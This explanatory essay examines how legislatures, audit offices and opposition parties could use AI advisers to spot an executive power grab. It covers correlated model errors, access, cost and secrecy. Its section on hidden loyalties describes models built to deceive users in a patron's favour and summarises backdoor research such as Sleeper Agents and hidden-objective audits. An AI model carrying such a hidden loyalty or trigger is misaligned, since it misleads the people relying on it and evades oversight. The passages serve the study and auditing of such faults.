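Shared mistakes do the most damage to the strictest rule. If the four advisers gave the same answer in just 10% of years, the share of alarms that are correct under the three-adviser rule would fall from 91% to 48%. An auditor who sees three AI advisers agree could therefore be far too confident if she assumes they reached their answers independently.

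If all four advisers missed the same attempts but raised false alarms independently, requiring two to agree would still cut false alarms to 1.4% of quiet years, but adding more advisers could not raise the detection rate above 60%.

One good adviser may also be better than several mediocre ones. If it caught 90% of attempts and raised a false alarm in 1% of quiet years, its alarms would be right 48% of the time. It would beat the two-of-four rule on both counts, even if the four advisers were independent.

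An 11% chance is far too low to justify accusing a president, and false alarms do political damage. But 11% is eleven times the usual risk, which is enough for the audit office to ask why nobody has paid the ballot printer. The same alarm points to a higher chance of an attempt when there are already grounds for suspicion. If the chance was 10% before the alarm, it rises to 57% afterwards.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

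Models from different AI companies make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models using two large sets of multiple-choice questions and a set of job applications. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

On a set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. Pairs of the 71 models tested did so 60% of the time on average. On another set, pairs of 349 models did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

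Comparing the models with random choice makes their shared errors look more unusual than they are, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and would attract people too. A few official answers may also be mistaken, in which case good models would be marked wrong together. Even so, an auditor may find that two advisers give the same plausible but wrong explanation.

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model marks another's answers. The marking model tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it shared the mistake. A second AI adviser checking an alarm could likewise approve a mistaken one if it shared the first adviser's error.

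*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 forecasting questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro compared this with figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds and concluded that the three models were in effect a single oracle.

That conclusion is too strong. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome coded as 0 or 1, so two forecasters' errors on the same question always include the same outcome. Suppose two people ignored the questions and each picked random numbers between 0 and 1. If half the questions resolved yes, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.75. The figure of 0.77 alone is therefore not enough to show that AI models think alike, and the human figures come from other research.

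Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, used a more practical test, which was whether a second model improves the combined forecast. For an average of B forecasts, a standard formula is

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²,

where pᵢ is one adviser's forecast, p̄ is the average forecast, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The last term measures how much the advisers differ. Suppose two advisers say 80% and 40%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20, but the error of their combined 60% forecast is only 0.16. If both had said 60%, combining them would have gained nothing.

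Aitchison and colleagues, who work for Mantic, tested every permitted combination of five forecasts from five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used two forecasts from a model they had trained and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. On its own, Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but its forecasts were less like the others'.

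The study reported no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact gains. Metaculus also found that combining bots helped only up to a point. The best bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten scored around −2, though the differences were noisy. Much larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots.

Combining forecasts can reduce error much less when the models share mistakes, as forecasts of COVID-19 cases show. Averaging 28 independent and unbiased models would in theory have reduced the error by 97%. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that the actual combined forecast reduced it by 34%.

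### When everyone chooses the best adviser

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. It may be the best available to each of them, but when it fails, it fails for all of them at once. Society can end up worse off than with noisier, independent judgements, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the result. If a court, an audit office and an opposition party all buy the adviser at the top of ForecastBench, each makes a sensible choice, but they may all miss the same plot.

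Hedden and Raghavan (2026) have since argued in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that sharing one algorithm in areas such as hiring and lending is less harmful than people suppose. They doubt, for instance, that it makes a person more likely to be turned away everywhere. But a country benefits if even one institution notices a power grab, so it has more reason to value advisers that make different mistakes.

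Buying models from different developers gives only limited protection against shared errors. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, with other features held constant. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that the number of providers can overstate how diverse a group of models is, and recommends measuring how the models behave. Using separate developers still protects against some failures, such as a hidden loyalty that one company has built into its model.

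Advisers can also miss the same things while disagreeing about what they find. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared product recommendations from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The two companies' models tended to leave out the same lesser-known brands but recommended different brands from among those they found. If warnings about power grabs followed the same pattern, two advisers might raise different false alarms but overlook the same obscure budget transfer.

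### Different evidence, questions and people

Four AI advisers that read the same news can all repeat the same false story. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tests attacks that add news articles to the material AI forecasters read. It first measured how much forecasts vary for no reason. When a small model forecast the same questions twice, its answers moved by an average of six percentage points. A small rise in an adviser's estimate may therefore be random variation, and a large one may come from a single planted report that several newspapers repeated.

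Giving the advisers different evidence is probably more useful than changing the brand of AI. If the audit office's adviser and the opposition party's work from separate material and each raises an alarm independently, the chance of an attempt in the earlier example rises from 1% to 59%. But if the auditors and the party waited for both alarms, they would catch only 36% of attempts, so they would do better to share the underlying clues.

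A shared prompt can also make advisers alike. Metaculus gives its own bots the same instructions. It tells them to describe how the event could happen and how it could fail to happen, and to give extra weight to the status quo. That extra weight makes sense for ordinary events and should prevent many false alarms, but four advisers with this prompt might all react slowly to a president who is about to break with the status quo.

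AI models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. An opposition analyst who asks why a decree is a coup may get a convincing case that it is, while a loyal member of the president's party may get reassurance from the same model. Asking models from four companies the same leading question wouldn't help. An institution could instead have one person write a neutral question without naming the institution, and ask each adviser for the best innocent explanation of the decree.

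Human analysts know things that AI doesn't, but their errors aren't automatically independent of AI's. Spiro found that, before ChatGPT, people's biases across five subjects already resembled those of later AI models, with a correlation of 0.87. Five subjects are too few to establish much, but it wouldn't be surprising if models that learned from human writing had picked up human mistakes.

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites a study of 991 people in which an AI assistant made their forecasts 24–28% more accurate. Forbidding analysts to use AI would therefore waste information. They could instead write down their own estimate before reading the AI's answer, then record any change. The institution would keep an independent human judgement and could later check whether the AI had improved it.

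Bright Line Watch's comparison suggests a way to divide the work between AI and people. AI found the admiral's candidacy, which the Metaculus crowd had overlooked, and people rejected several events that AI had counted too readily. An audit office could let several AI advisers search widely and have an analyst check each clue against the original document before anyone reads a warning aloud. The analyst would catch some false alarms this way, but she would also need time to examine records that no adviser had flagged, to find plots they had all missed.

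## Access, supply and cost

Anyone can buy a capable AI adviser, so legislatures and opposition parties may seem to have what they need already. Even presidents may use the same products as everyone else. TIME reported that in December 2025 President Trump asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, how Venezuelans might respond if the United States captured their president. An opposition researcher could have asked Grok the same question. Trump ordered the capture a month later. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records* describes a letter in which two senior Democrats asked Trump whether he had been taking advice from Grok.

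Two offices that use the same model may not get equally useful advice, because usefulness also depends on what each office lets the model do, how soon it gets new models and how much computing power it can pay for.

| Kind of access | What an audit office could do with it |
|---|---|
| Chat tools | Paste in a ministry's accounts and ask about them |
| Agents that work through files | Have the AI open thousands of records itself and compare them |
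| Restricted frontier models | Use a model that the developer offers only to approved customers |
| Early access | Use a new model weeks before its wider release |
| Large amounts of computing | Run hundreds of copies at once, or one search for days |

An auditor using a chat tool has to paste in the presidential guard's budget herself, which she will do only if she already suspects something. An agent that can search the records could find a suspicious transfer in files nobody had thought to open. For noticing a plot, this ability to search probably matters more than a slightly better model.

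### What Congress, the courts and others can use

In March 2026 the Senate's Sergeant at Arms, who oversees the chamber's cybersecurity, approved Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for use with official Senate data. Under the previous rules, from 2023, staff could use chatbots only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. Copilot was already part of the Senate's software, and each employee could also get a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*.

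NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* reported that the Senate still barred AI agents in September. Senate rules forbid AI platforms from opening shared folders, email or internal chats on their own. A committee lawyer could paste in a witness's testimony and some budget papers and ask for contradictions, but she couldn't have an agent search the committee's archive for them. A Senate staffer told NPR that officials were vetting more advanced tools for particular uses, with no date for a decision.

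Claude, made by Anthropic, was not among the three tools. The approvals came shortly after the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but the timing doesn't establish a connection. He addressed the order to agencies, not to Congress, and the Sergeant at Arms did not answer FedScoop's questions about the approvals. A staffer told NPR that the House of Representatives allows some uses of Anthropic's tools.

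The House has gone a little further than the Senate. In 2025 it began offering staff a version of Copilot that they can connect to their email and stored files, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). POPVOX, whose foundation trains congressional staff, puts the rollout at roughly 6,000 one-year licences. But this kind of assistant generally handles one task at a time and needs a person at the keyboard for each step, according to Wilson, the foundation's managing director, in a newsletter for congressional staff.

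In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) told a House subcommittee that security reviews of new tools for the House often lasted more than a year, and that some applicants never got a formal reply. She blamed a process that puts minor updates through the same review as tools that read constituents' private data. The House may have sped up since, because its AI centre supported recommendations for 15 services in the first half of 2026, according to the Office of the Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026).

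Some of this caution is justified, since an agent that can read every committee file could also leak those files. But Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute told NPR that officials have an incentive to delay, because they expect to be blamed if anything goes wrong. He thought the Senate's leaders could speed up approval by asking for it. The majority's leaders may therefore have a good deal of influence over whether the minority gets agents.

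In July 2025 the US judiciary's administrative office issued interim guidance that lets courts use and test AI but warns judges against delegating core work to it, such as deciding cases. The guidance doesn't provide an AI adviser that could help a court plan for an emergency. Federal discount agreements have covered the judicial branch as well as Congress, so the lack of an approved use is probably a bigger obstacle than price.

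Among the watchdogs, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) is relatively well placed. It has an Innovation Lab, which is why Wilson left it out of her proposed fund for testing AI at congressional support agencies. FedScoop reported that GAO had found that Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini all gave information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack. But that audit of the products' dangers doesn't show that GAO can run agents across the government records it holds.

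The Congressional Research Service, which writes policy analysis for members of Congress, has spent years testing AI on bill summaries and still has a backlog of thousands of bills. In March 2026 the acting Librarian of Congress, who oversees the service, asked for $5.4 million for a platform for training models on confidential congressional data. He said the service couldn't accept a single false statement or bad citation. Wilson objected that no AI system can meet that standard, so the platform might go unused. The standard could safely be lower for an AI adviser that only suggests which records an analyst should check.

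Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has been developing its own AI suite, Ulysses, since 2018, mainly to classify bills and sort public comments. Building its own tools makes the chamber less dependent on a vendor. The European Parliament disabled built-in AI features on members' work devices in February 2026 because of worries about data security, Politico reported. Neither parliament has given its members an agent that looks for signs of a power grab.

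Opposition parties can avoid these approval processes if they use only public material and their own equipment. In November 2026 it emerged that an aide to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had used Claude to build a program called Caucus Pulse. It tracked the public statements of the party's own members, using tens of thousands of social media posts that the aide had bought. Jeffries's office described it as a short-lived personal experiment that used no official resources, according to Truthout's *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members*. A similar program could track the president's speeches and appointments, so for this kind of work the objection that everyone already has the same adviser is mostly right.

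### A month's head start for the executive

Some models are not on general sale. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model with an advanced ability to find and exploit software flaws, to about 50 partners. In June it offered the next version, Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, and released Fable 5, a related model with safeguards, to the public. Anthropic held Mythos back over concerns about hacking rather than political strategy, so a committee studying an emergency decree may lose little by using Fable.

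Early access favours the executive more directly. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting AI developers to give "the Federal Government" their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), doesn't mention Congress or the courts. The term "Federal Government" ordinarily covers both, but the order assigns the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other parts of the executive. The National Security Agency's director decides which models qualify.

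Congress and the courts are not guaranteed early access to AI models under the executive order. The government and developers are supposed to choose the trusted partners together, so a congressional office could perhaps become one, but the stated purpose is to protect critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and developers still decide when to release their models, as WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* points out. A developer could offer the Government Accountability Office the same 30 days of early access, unless the detailed terms forbid it.

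The White House had reportedly finished the framework on time, but as of August it had not disclosed those terms or said who had seen them. Five Democratic senators wrote to officials to ask how the administration limits access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk. Three of them, Kirsten Gillibrand, Mark Warner and Mark Kelly, sit on the Senate's intelligence committee, so even members with unusual access to secrets apparently lacked a clear answer.

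The order concerns cybersecurity, and agencies that only test a model for hacking ability would learn little about keeping a president in office. But the order leaves the limits on use to the framework. Three days later, a separate presidential memorandum told the security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These officials could use the models in their daily work, and some of them handle records that a legislature can't see.

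Getting a new model a month late probably matters less than having no agents, unless the new model is far better than the last. Computing power could matter more. In July 2025, four AI companies signed contracts with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million each. With a budget that size, an office can use hundreds of copies of a model to test variations of a plan, while a committee can test only a few.

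The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 elections hasn't yet changed any of this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists many promised investigations and a new cross-party House caucus that would assess incidents in which AI systems malfunction or are compromised, but no new AI tools for Congress and no share in early access. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, complained to an interviewer about the Senate's "crazy rules" and hoped the chamber would let offices connect outside systems in 2027.

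### How an executive can interrupt the supply

The executive can also affect what other institutions can buy. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Defense Department were negotiating over how the military could use Claude, and Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

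Congress and the courts also lost a discount because of the executive's dispute with the seller. The General Services Administration (GSA), the executive's purchasing agency, had negotiated a deal that made Claude available to all three branches for $1. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that GSA ended the deal that day. The order didn't forbid Congress and the courts to use Claude, because they buy through their own contracts.

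A federal judge blocked the president's directive on 26 March, and GSA then restored Anthropic to its purchasing lists. In August the same judge struck down one of the two legal designations that Hegseth had used, but in September a federal appeals court upheld the other, so the Defense Department can keep removing Anthropic's products from its own systems. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request.

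The appeals court's reasoning could weaken the protection that law-following AI is supposed to give. The court found it reasonable for the department to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, and held that the department did not need to show a hostile motive. Its evidence included a case in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). A department might use the same argument to replace a model that refuses unlawful orders, although the court did not consider such a case.

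A second intervention affected every customer. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on the company's own staff. Anthropic could not easily tell American users from foreign ones, so it disabled both models for everybody, three days after their release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and it considered the bypass minor.

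Members of Congress had no better explanation. Six days later a cross-party House group was still demanding one, Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, though S&P Global describes this as a partial reversal. Fable returned with extra safeguards that sent some cybersecurity questions to an older model.

No one has shown that the Commerce Department was trying to deprive Congress of analysis, and Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. An office that could switch to one of them would have lost some quality and perhaps a day's work. But the outage lasted 18 days, which in the example of the postponed election would be 43% of the six weeks between the first signs and the vote.

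Foreign parliaments are at greater risk than Congress of losing access to American models. If Anthropic had found a way to separate American users from foreign ones, it could have restored Fable to Americans while a foreign legislature remained without it. A contract with a second company would help if the first had a dispute with the government, but if the second company were also American, it would be subject to the same export law. According to the five senators, OpenAI also limited access to its GPT-5.6 model after talks with the administration.

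### Loyalties hidden in a model

A supplier could also leave the service running but give its customers a dishonest adviser. Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups warns of secret loyalties, which are aims that someone builds into a model so that it serves a particular person while appearing to serve its users. An adviser secretly loyal to the president might report accurately on the generals, the budget and foreign threats, and mislead its users only when the evidence pointed to the president. Until then, an audit office could check its forecasts for years and find no fault.

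Researchers have deliberately built simpler faults of this kind. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The models kept doing this after standard safety training. In an AI political adviser, the trigger could be a name or an office instead of a year.

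*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues, suggests what it takes to find such a fault. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that training produces, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, and failed. Most legislatures and parties that buy a commercial service are in the fourth team's position. The comparison proves little, because only one team worked under that limit. Neither experiment found a secret loyalty in a product on sale.

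An institution can still run its own tests. It could give the adviser two copies of the same records, with the president's name in one and a general's in the other, and compare the findings. This would catch a crude loyalty but might miss one that responds to other clues, such as the address of the presidential palace. A better check would require the developer to let trusted outsiders inspect the weights and training data. Buying from a second developer would also give some protection.

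### A model on the institution's own machines

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy. Once an audit office has one of these open-weight models on its own server, neither the developer nor the executive can switch it off remotely. The office's analysts could keep working through a shutdown like the one in June, or after a supplier cancelled their account in a dispute.

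Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best commercial ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that they were about a year behind, and in 2025 that the average gap was about three months. Epoch used different methods for the two estimates, so the gap may not have shrunk that much. As a fallback, a model several months behind would be far better than none, particularly for comparing records an analyst has already collected.

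Having the weights also lets inspectors examine a model more closely, but it doesn't prove that the model is honest. Many strong open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and a legislature might reasonably worry about whose interests they serve. The five senators feared that sudden restrictions on American models would push customers towards Chinese ones. An office could reduce the risk of using a Chinese model by running it on a server with no internet connection. This would stop the model from sending records abroad, but it could still give slanted answers.

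The server could cost more than a commercial service. Renting eight specialised chips all year at an assumed $3 per chip-hour would cost about $210,000. But a rented server still depends on a supplier who can end the service, so a true fallback requires a machine the institution owns and someone on staff who can run it. Wilson advises against building custom models through multi-year contracts, because the models would be out of date on delivery. A downloaded model avoids that delay, and staff can replace it when a better one appears.

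### What an adviser costs

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of an English word long. Suppose a model costs $4 for every million tokens it reads and $20 for every million it writes. An audit office has it read 50 million tokens a day, perhaps 125,000 pages, and write 5 million. The daily cost is

50 × $4 + 5 × $20 = $300,

or about $110,000 a year. That is roughly what the whole House spent on AI from identifiable vendors in the year to March 2026, which Gizmodo gives as $113,740. The House's actual use is much larger, since the count leaves out free accounts and AI that comes with other software, such as Copilot, as Quartz (2026) notes.

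Long investigations cost more because an agent may reread its material at every step. If it starts with 200,000 tokens of records and takes 100 steps, it reads 20 million tokens, which costs $80. Writing 2,000 tokens at each step adds $4. Ten such investigations a day would cost about $307,000 a year, and a hundred a day about $3.1 million. Developers often charge less for text that a model has recently read, so the actual cost could be much lower.

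| Item | Approximate cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Daily reading and writing | $110,000 a year | The prices and workload above |
| Ten long investigations a day | $307,000 a year | 100 steps each, no discount for rereading |
| Eight rented chips for an open-weight model | $210,000 a year | $3 per chip-hour |
| Six staff | $1 million a year | Wilson's request for a new House office that would start with six people |
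| A platform for confidential data | $5.4 million | The request for the Congressional Research Service |

People cost far more than tokens in this estimate. Someone has to secure the system, check its findings against the original documents and decide what to tell the legislature. Wilson's six staff would train House staff to use AI, and analysts or security engineers might earn more than they would. The platform request shows how much an institution may pay before it trusts an AI system with its most sensitive records, although the request covered more than an adviser would need.

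Established congressional agencies could afford the basic version of the adviser. Daily reading, ten long investigations and six staff would cost about $1.4 million. That is 2% of the $70 million Congress gave the Congressional Budget Office in the 2024 fiscal year, 1% of the $136 million it gave the Congressional Research Service and less than 0.2% of the $812 million it gave GAO. The $5.4 million platform would take 4% of the research service's budget.

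Congress is discussing smaller amounts. Wilson asked for $650,000 to let eight support agencies compare AI products for a year, including $250,000 for the Congressional Budget Office and $100,000 for the Congressional Research Service. The research service's share wouldn't cover the daily reading in the example. A small opposition party could probably pay for tokens but may not be able to afford a million dollars for staff, in which case it would have to rely on a few people who already do other work.

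The executive can spend much more than an audit office. One Defense Department contract, if it reached its $200 million ceiling, would pay for the audit office's daily reading about 1,800 times over. Some of that money would go to things other than tokens, and a second thousand copies of a model add less than the first. Even so, an audit office shouldn't expect to test as many plans as a president's staff could, and would do better to spend its smaller budget on analyzing records that only it can see.

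### Cheap offers and dependence

For a while, American government offices could use Claude for $1 under a 2025 agreement, and Google charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini. These prices let an office try an AI adviser without a budget dispute, but an office that has reorganised its work around one product may find it hard to stop using it when the price rises.

The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026) reports that GSA announced new terms on 27 October 2026. Anthropic would charge for use at 40% below its normal rates, and the terms would cover Congress and the courts as well as executive agencies. OpenAI had already agreed to a 50% discount for 27 months, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026). A 40% discount would reduce the audit office's $110,000 to about $66,000, a good price but far above the earlier $1.

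Paying by use makes costs hard to predict, and FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* quotes an analyst who warns that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. An audit office would be a heavy user when it most needed the adviser. If its daily use rose twentyfold for six weeks before an election, it would spend $252,000 at full price, more than two years' normal cost. An office with a fixed monthly limit could lose access to its adviser in the first week of a crisis, so the legislature should approve in advance an emergency reserve that the office can spend without asking the executive.

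The executive's purchasing agency also negotiates these discounts, and in February it showed it could end one in a day. A legislature can use the cheap offer while it lasts, but it should budget for the full price and sign its own contract with a notice period. It could also copy a rule from Wilson's proposed fund, which would require every agency to compare at least two platforms before choosing one. If staff repeat that comparison each year with real audit questions, they will know how much worse the second platform is before they have to rely on it.

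## Secrecy

An audit office with an affordable AI adviser may still lack the records that would expose a plot. In the case of the president who plans to postpone an election, the brigade's orders are secret and the president's lawyers hold the draft decree. Legislators, judges and auditors therefore need access to some of the executive's secrets. They also have to protect their own, because a president who knows which transfers they are checking can hide the next one.

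### What the executive may withhold

In the United States, the agency that produces a document decides how secret it is. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), the label is Confidential if disclosure would damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

Members of Congress and federal judges need no security clearance, because they hold constitutional offices. But ClearanceJobs (2023) points out that what a member sees depends largely on committee seats, which party leaders control. Aides do need clearances. Each representative may have only two cleared aides, and neither may see the most tightly held intelligence. A committee's chair decides which committee jobs come with a clearance, so the minority depends on the majority to get its analysts cleared.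 Members rely on aides to sift documents, but POGO's *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* warns that the aides often lack the clearance to do it.

An AI adviser could help sift classified material, but not on an ordinary office computer. Senate policy bars classified information from personal computer systems, and House offices may store Top Secret papers only in a certified secure room. The adviser would have to run inside such a room, probably as an open-weight model on a machine with no internet connection.

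The president usually reports covert operations to the intelligence committees of both chambers, but in extraordinary circumstances may tell only the "Gang of Eight", made up of the party leaders in each chamber and the two most senior members of each intelligence committee. By custom, the committees' leaders don't share what they hear with other members. The Congressional Research Service found that arguably no statute prohibits such sharing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*.

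Limited briefings can hide even a large programme for years. The CIA began detaining and interrogating terrorism suspects in secret in 2002. Feinstein (2014), then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, recalled in her speech *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* that the CIA briefed only the committee's chair and vice chair on the programme until September 2006. The other members heard about it hours before President George W. Bush told the public.

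Executive privilege is a president's claim that he may keep confidential advice and discussions from Congress and the courts. In 1974 the Supreme Court accepted that the privilege exists but still ordered Richard Nixon to give tape recordings to a prosecutor. A president would probably claim the privilege for a draft decree that his lawyers had written, and a court might not settle the dispute until after the election date. Judges also see only what the parties bring them, and the government can ask them to exclude evidence as a state secret.

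In the United Kingdom, most members of Parliament have no right to see secret documents. The Justice and Security Act 2013 gives that access to the Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members drawn from both houses. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. A minister can refuse to give the committee sensitive information on national security grounds, and the committee normally can't examine an intelligence operation that is under way.

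The prime minister also sees the committee's reports before Parliament does, and can require the committee to leave out passages that would harm the agencies' work. In October 2019 the committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference, and he didn't clear it until after that December's election. The leader of the opposition may receive confidential briefings, but the government decides what they cover. British judges can hear secret evidence in closed sessions, where a security-cleared lawyer represents the side that can't see it. In both countries, a head of government planning a self-coup would have some say in who learned about it.

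### Working from public signs

Without inside records, an AI adviser has only public material. It could notice that the president has put loyal officers in charge of the units around the capital, but not whether those officers have agreed to act, or when. South Korea's opposition also didn't know in advance the date of the 2024 martial law declaration.

An adviser that finds no signs of a takeover in public sources has only weak evidence that the country is safe. Forethought argues that takeovers usually need secrecy because too many people would oppose them, so plotters have good reason to leave few public signs. Leaks may also become rarer. O'Keefe and colleagues note that many American scandals, including the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, became public because employees spoke up. They expect developers to build the executive's AI to keep secrets, and think officials may give it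 their most controversial work for that reason.

An adviser limited to public material can still identify which secret would settle the question, such as the training order that is supposed to explain the brigade's move. A committee could then ask for one document instead of thousands. But the defence ministry would learn from the request what the committee suspects, and a similar request helped provoke the CIA's search of Senate files in 2014.

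### Senate investigators on a CIA network

In December 2007 the Senate Intelligence Committee learned from the New York Times that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of some interrogations. Two aides spent months reading the agency's written records of the interrogations and found far harsher treatment than the CIA had described. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full investigation.

The committee wanted the documents in its own offices. The CIA's director, Leon Panetta, offered instead to make them available in a building in northern Virginia, on computers the agency would own and run. Feinstein accepted on the condition that the committee would have its own network drive and that the CIA's technicians would not share what they saw there with colleagues. The two sides discussed these conditions in letters.

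The two sides never signed a final agreement. Each time investigators logged in, they saw a warning that the CIA might monitor the system and that users had no expectation of privacy. The agency's security staff monitored the whole network, including the Senate's part, according to the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015).

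In 2010 the CIA withdrew more than 900 documents that it had already given the investigators. Feinstein said that CIA staff first denied this, then blamed contractors and finally the White House, which denied ordering it. The agency apologised and promised not to do it again. That year the investigators found draft summaries that CIA staff had written for Panetta. Feinstein said this "Panetta review" acknowledged serious wrongdoing, some of which the agency's official response to the investigation later disputed.

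In November 2013 the committee asked for the complete review, and the CIA refused. A CIA lawyer suspected that the investigators already had part of the review because of the request, a similarly worded passage in their draft report, and a remark by one of them. In January 2014 technicians searched the Senate's drive on the instructions of CIA lawyers and found the documents. The new director, John Brennan, ordered a halt on 14 January, but the agency's security office then searched the investigators' emails by keyword and read some of them. In February the CIA's acting general counsel reported the investigators to the Justice Department for a possible crime.

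Two internal reviews disagreed about who was to blame. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) concluded that five employees had entered the Senate's drives improperly and that the accusation against the investigators had no factual basis. Dilanian (2014) reported in *CIA director apologizes for Senate computer searches* that Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders. Brennan then convened an accountability board, which found that the five had acted reasonably, given their duty to protect secrets and the lack of a signed agreement, and recommended no punishment. The board did accept that security staff had improperly read five Senate emails.

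The board advised the CIA to sign terms in advance for any future shared network, covering who owns it, who monitors it and what happens after a suspected breach. This is sensible, but signed terms might not have protected the investigators. Wyden (2014), in *Wyden Statement on CIA Search of Computers Used by Senate Intelligence Committee*, pointed out that the CIA had itself told a court that the work on these computers was "the property of the Committee". A clearer agreement would have strengthened the Senate's complaint afterwards, but to keep its files private, the committee needed a drive that the CIA couldn't open.

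### What a question gives away

In February 2026, the Justice Department let members of Congress read unredacted files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, but only on four computers in a department building and without aides or phones. On 11 February, Attorney General Pam Bondi came to a hearing with a printed list of the searches Representative Pramila Jayapal had made, according to *House speaker condemns Trump Justice Department monitoring of lawmakers’ Epstein document review* (Lybrand, Grayer and Raju, 2026). The department said it logs all searches to protect victims' information.

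Jayapal had read the files about 23 hours earlier, according to a letter from House Oversight Committee Democrats (2026). She told NOTUS that Bondi wanted to know which emails the committee would ask about. Even Speaker Mike Johnson, a close ally of the president, called the tracking inappropriate. Axios' *Dems tell DOJ to "immediately cease" Epstein files "spying"* (2026) reported that Democrats demanded to read the files at the Capitol, with some of their staff and without monitoring.

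The department may really have kept the log to protect victims, but an attorney general can use the same log to prepare for a hearing. She would learn more from a conversation with an AI adviser than from a list of searches, because an auditor might ask the adviser which commanders would obey an unlawful order, paste in an informant's tip and explain why she believes it.

Routine checks reveal less. Suppose an audit office has real grounds for suspicion in 5% of weeks. It checks the presidential guard's accounts in 60% of those weeks and in 2% of the others. An official who sees the check in the logs can work out the chance that the office is suspicious:

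(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 61%.

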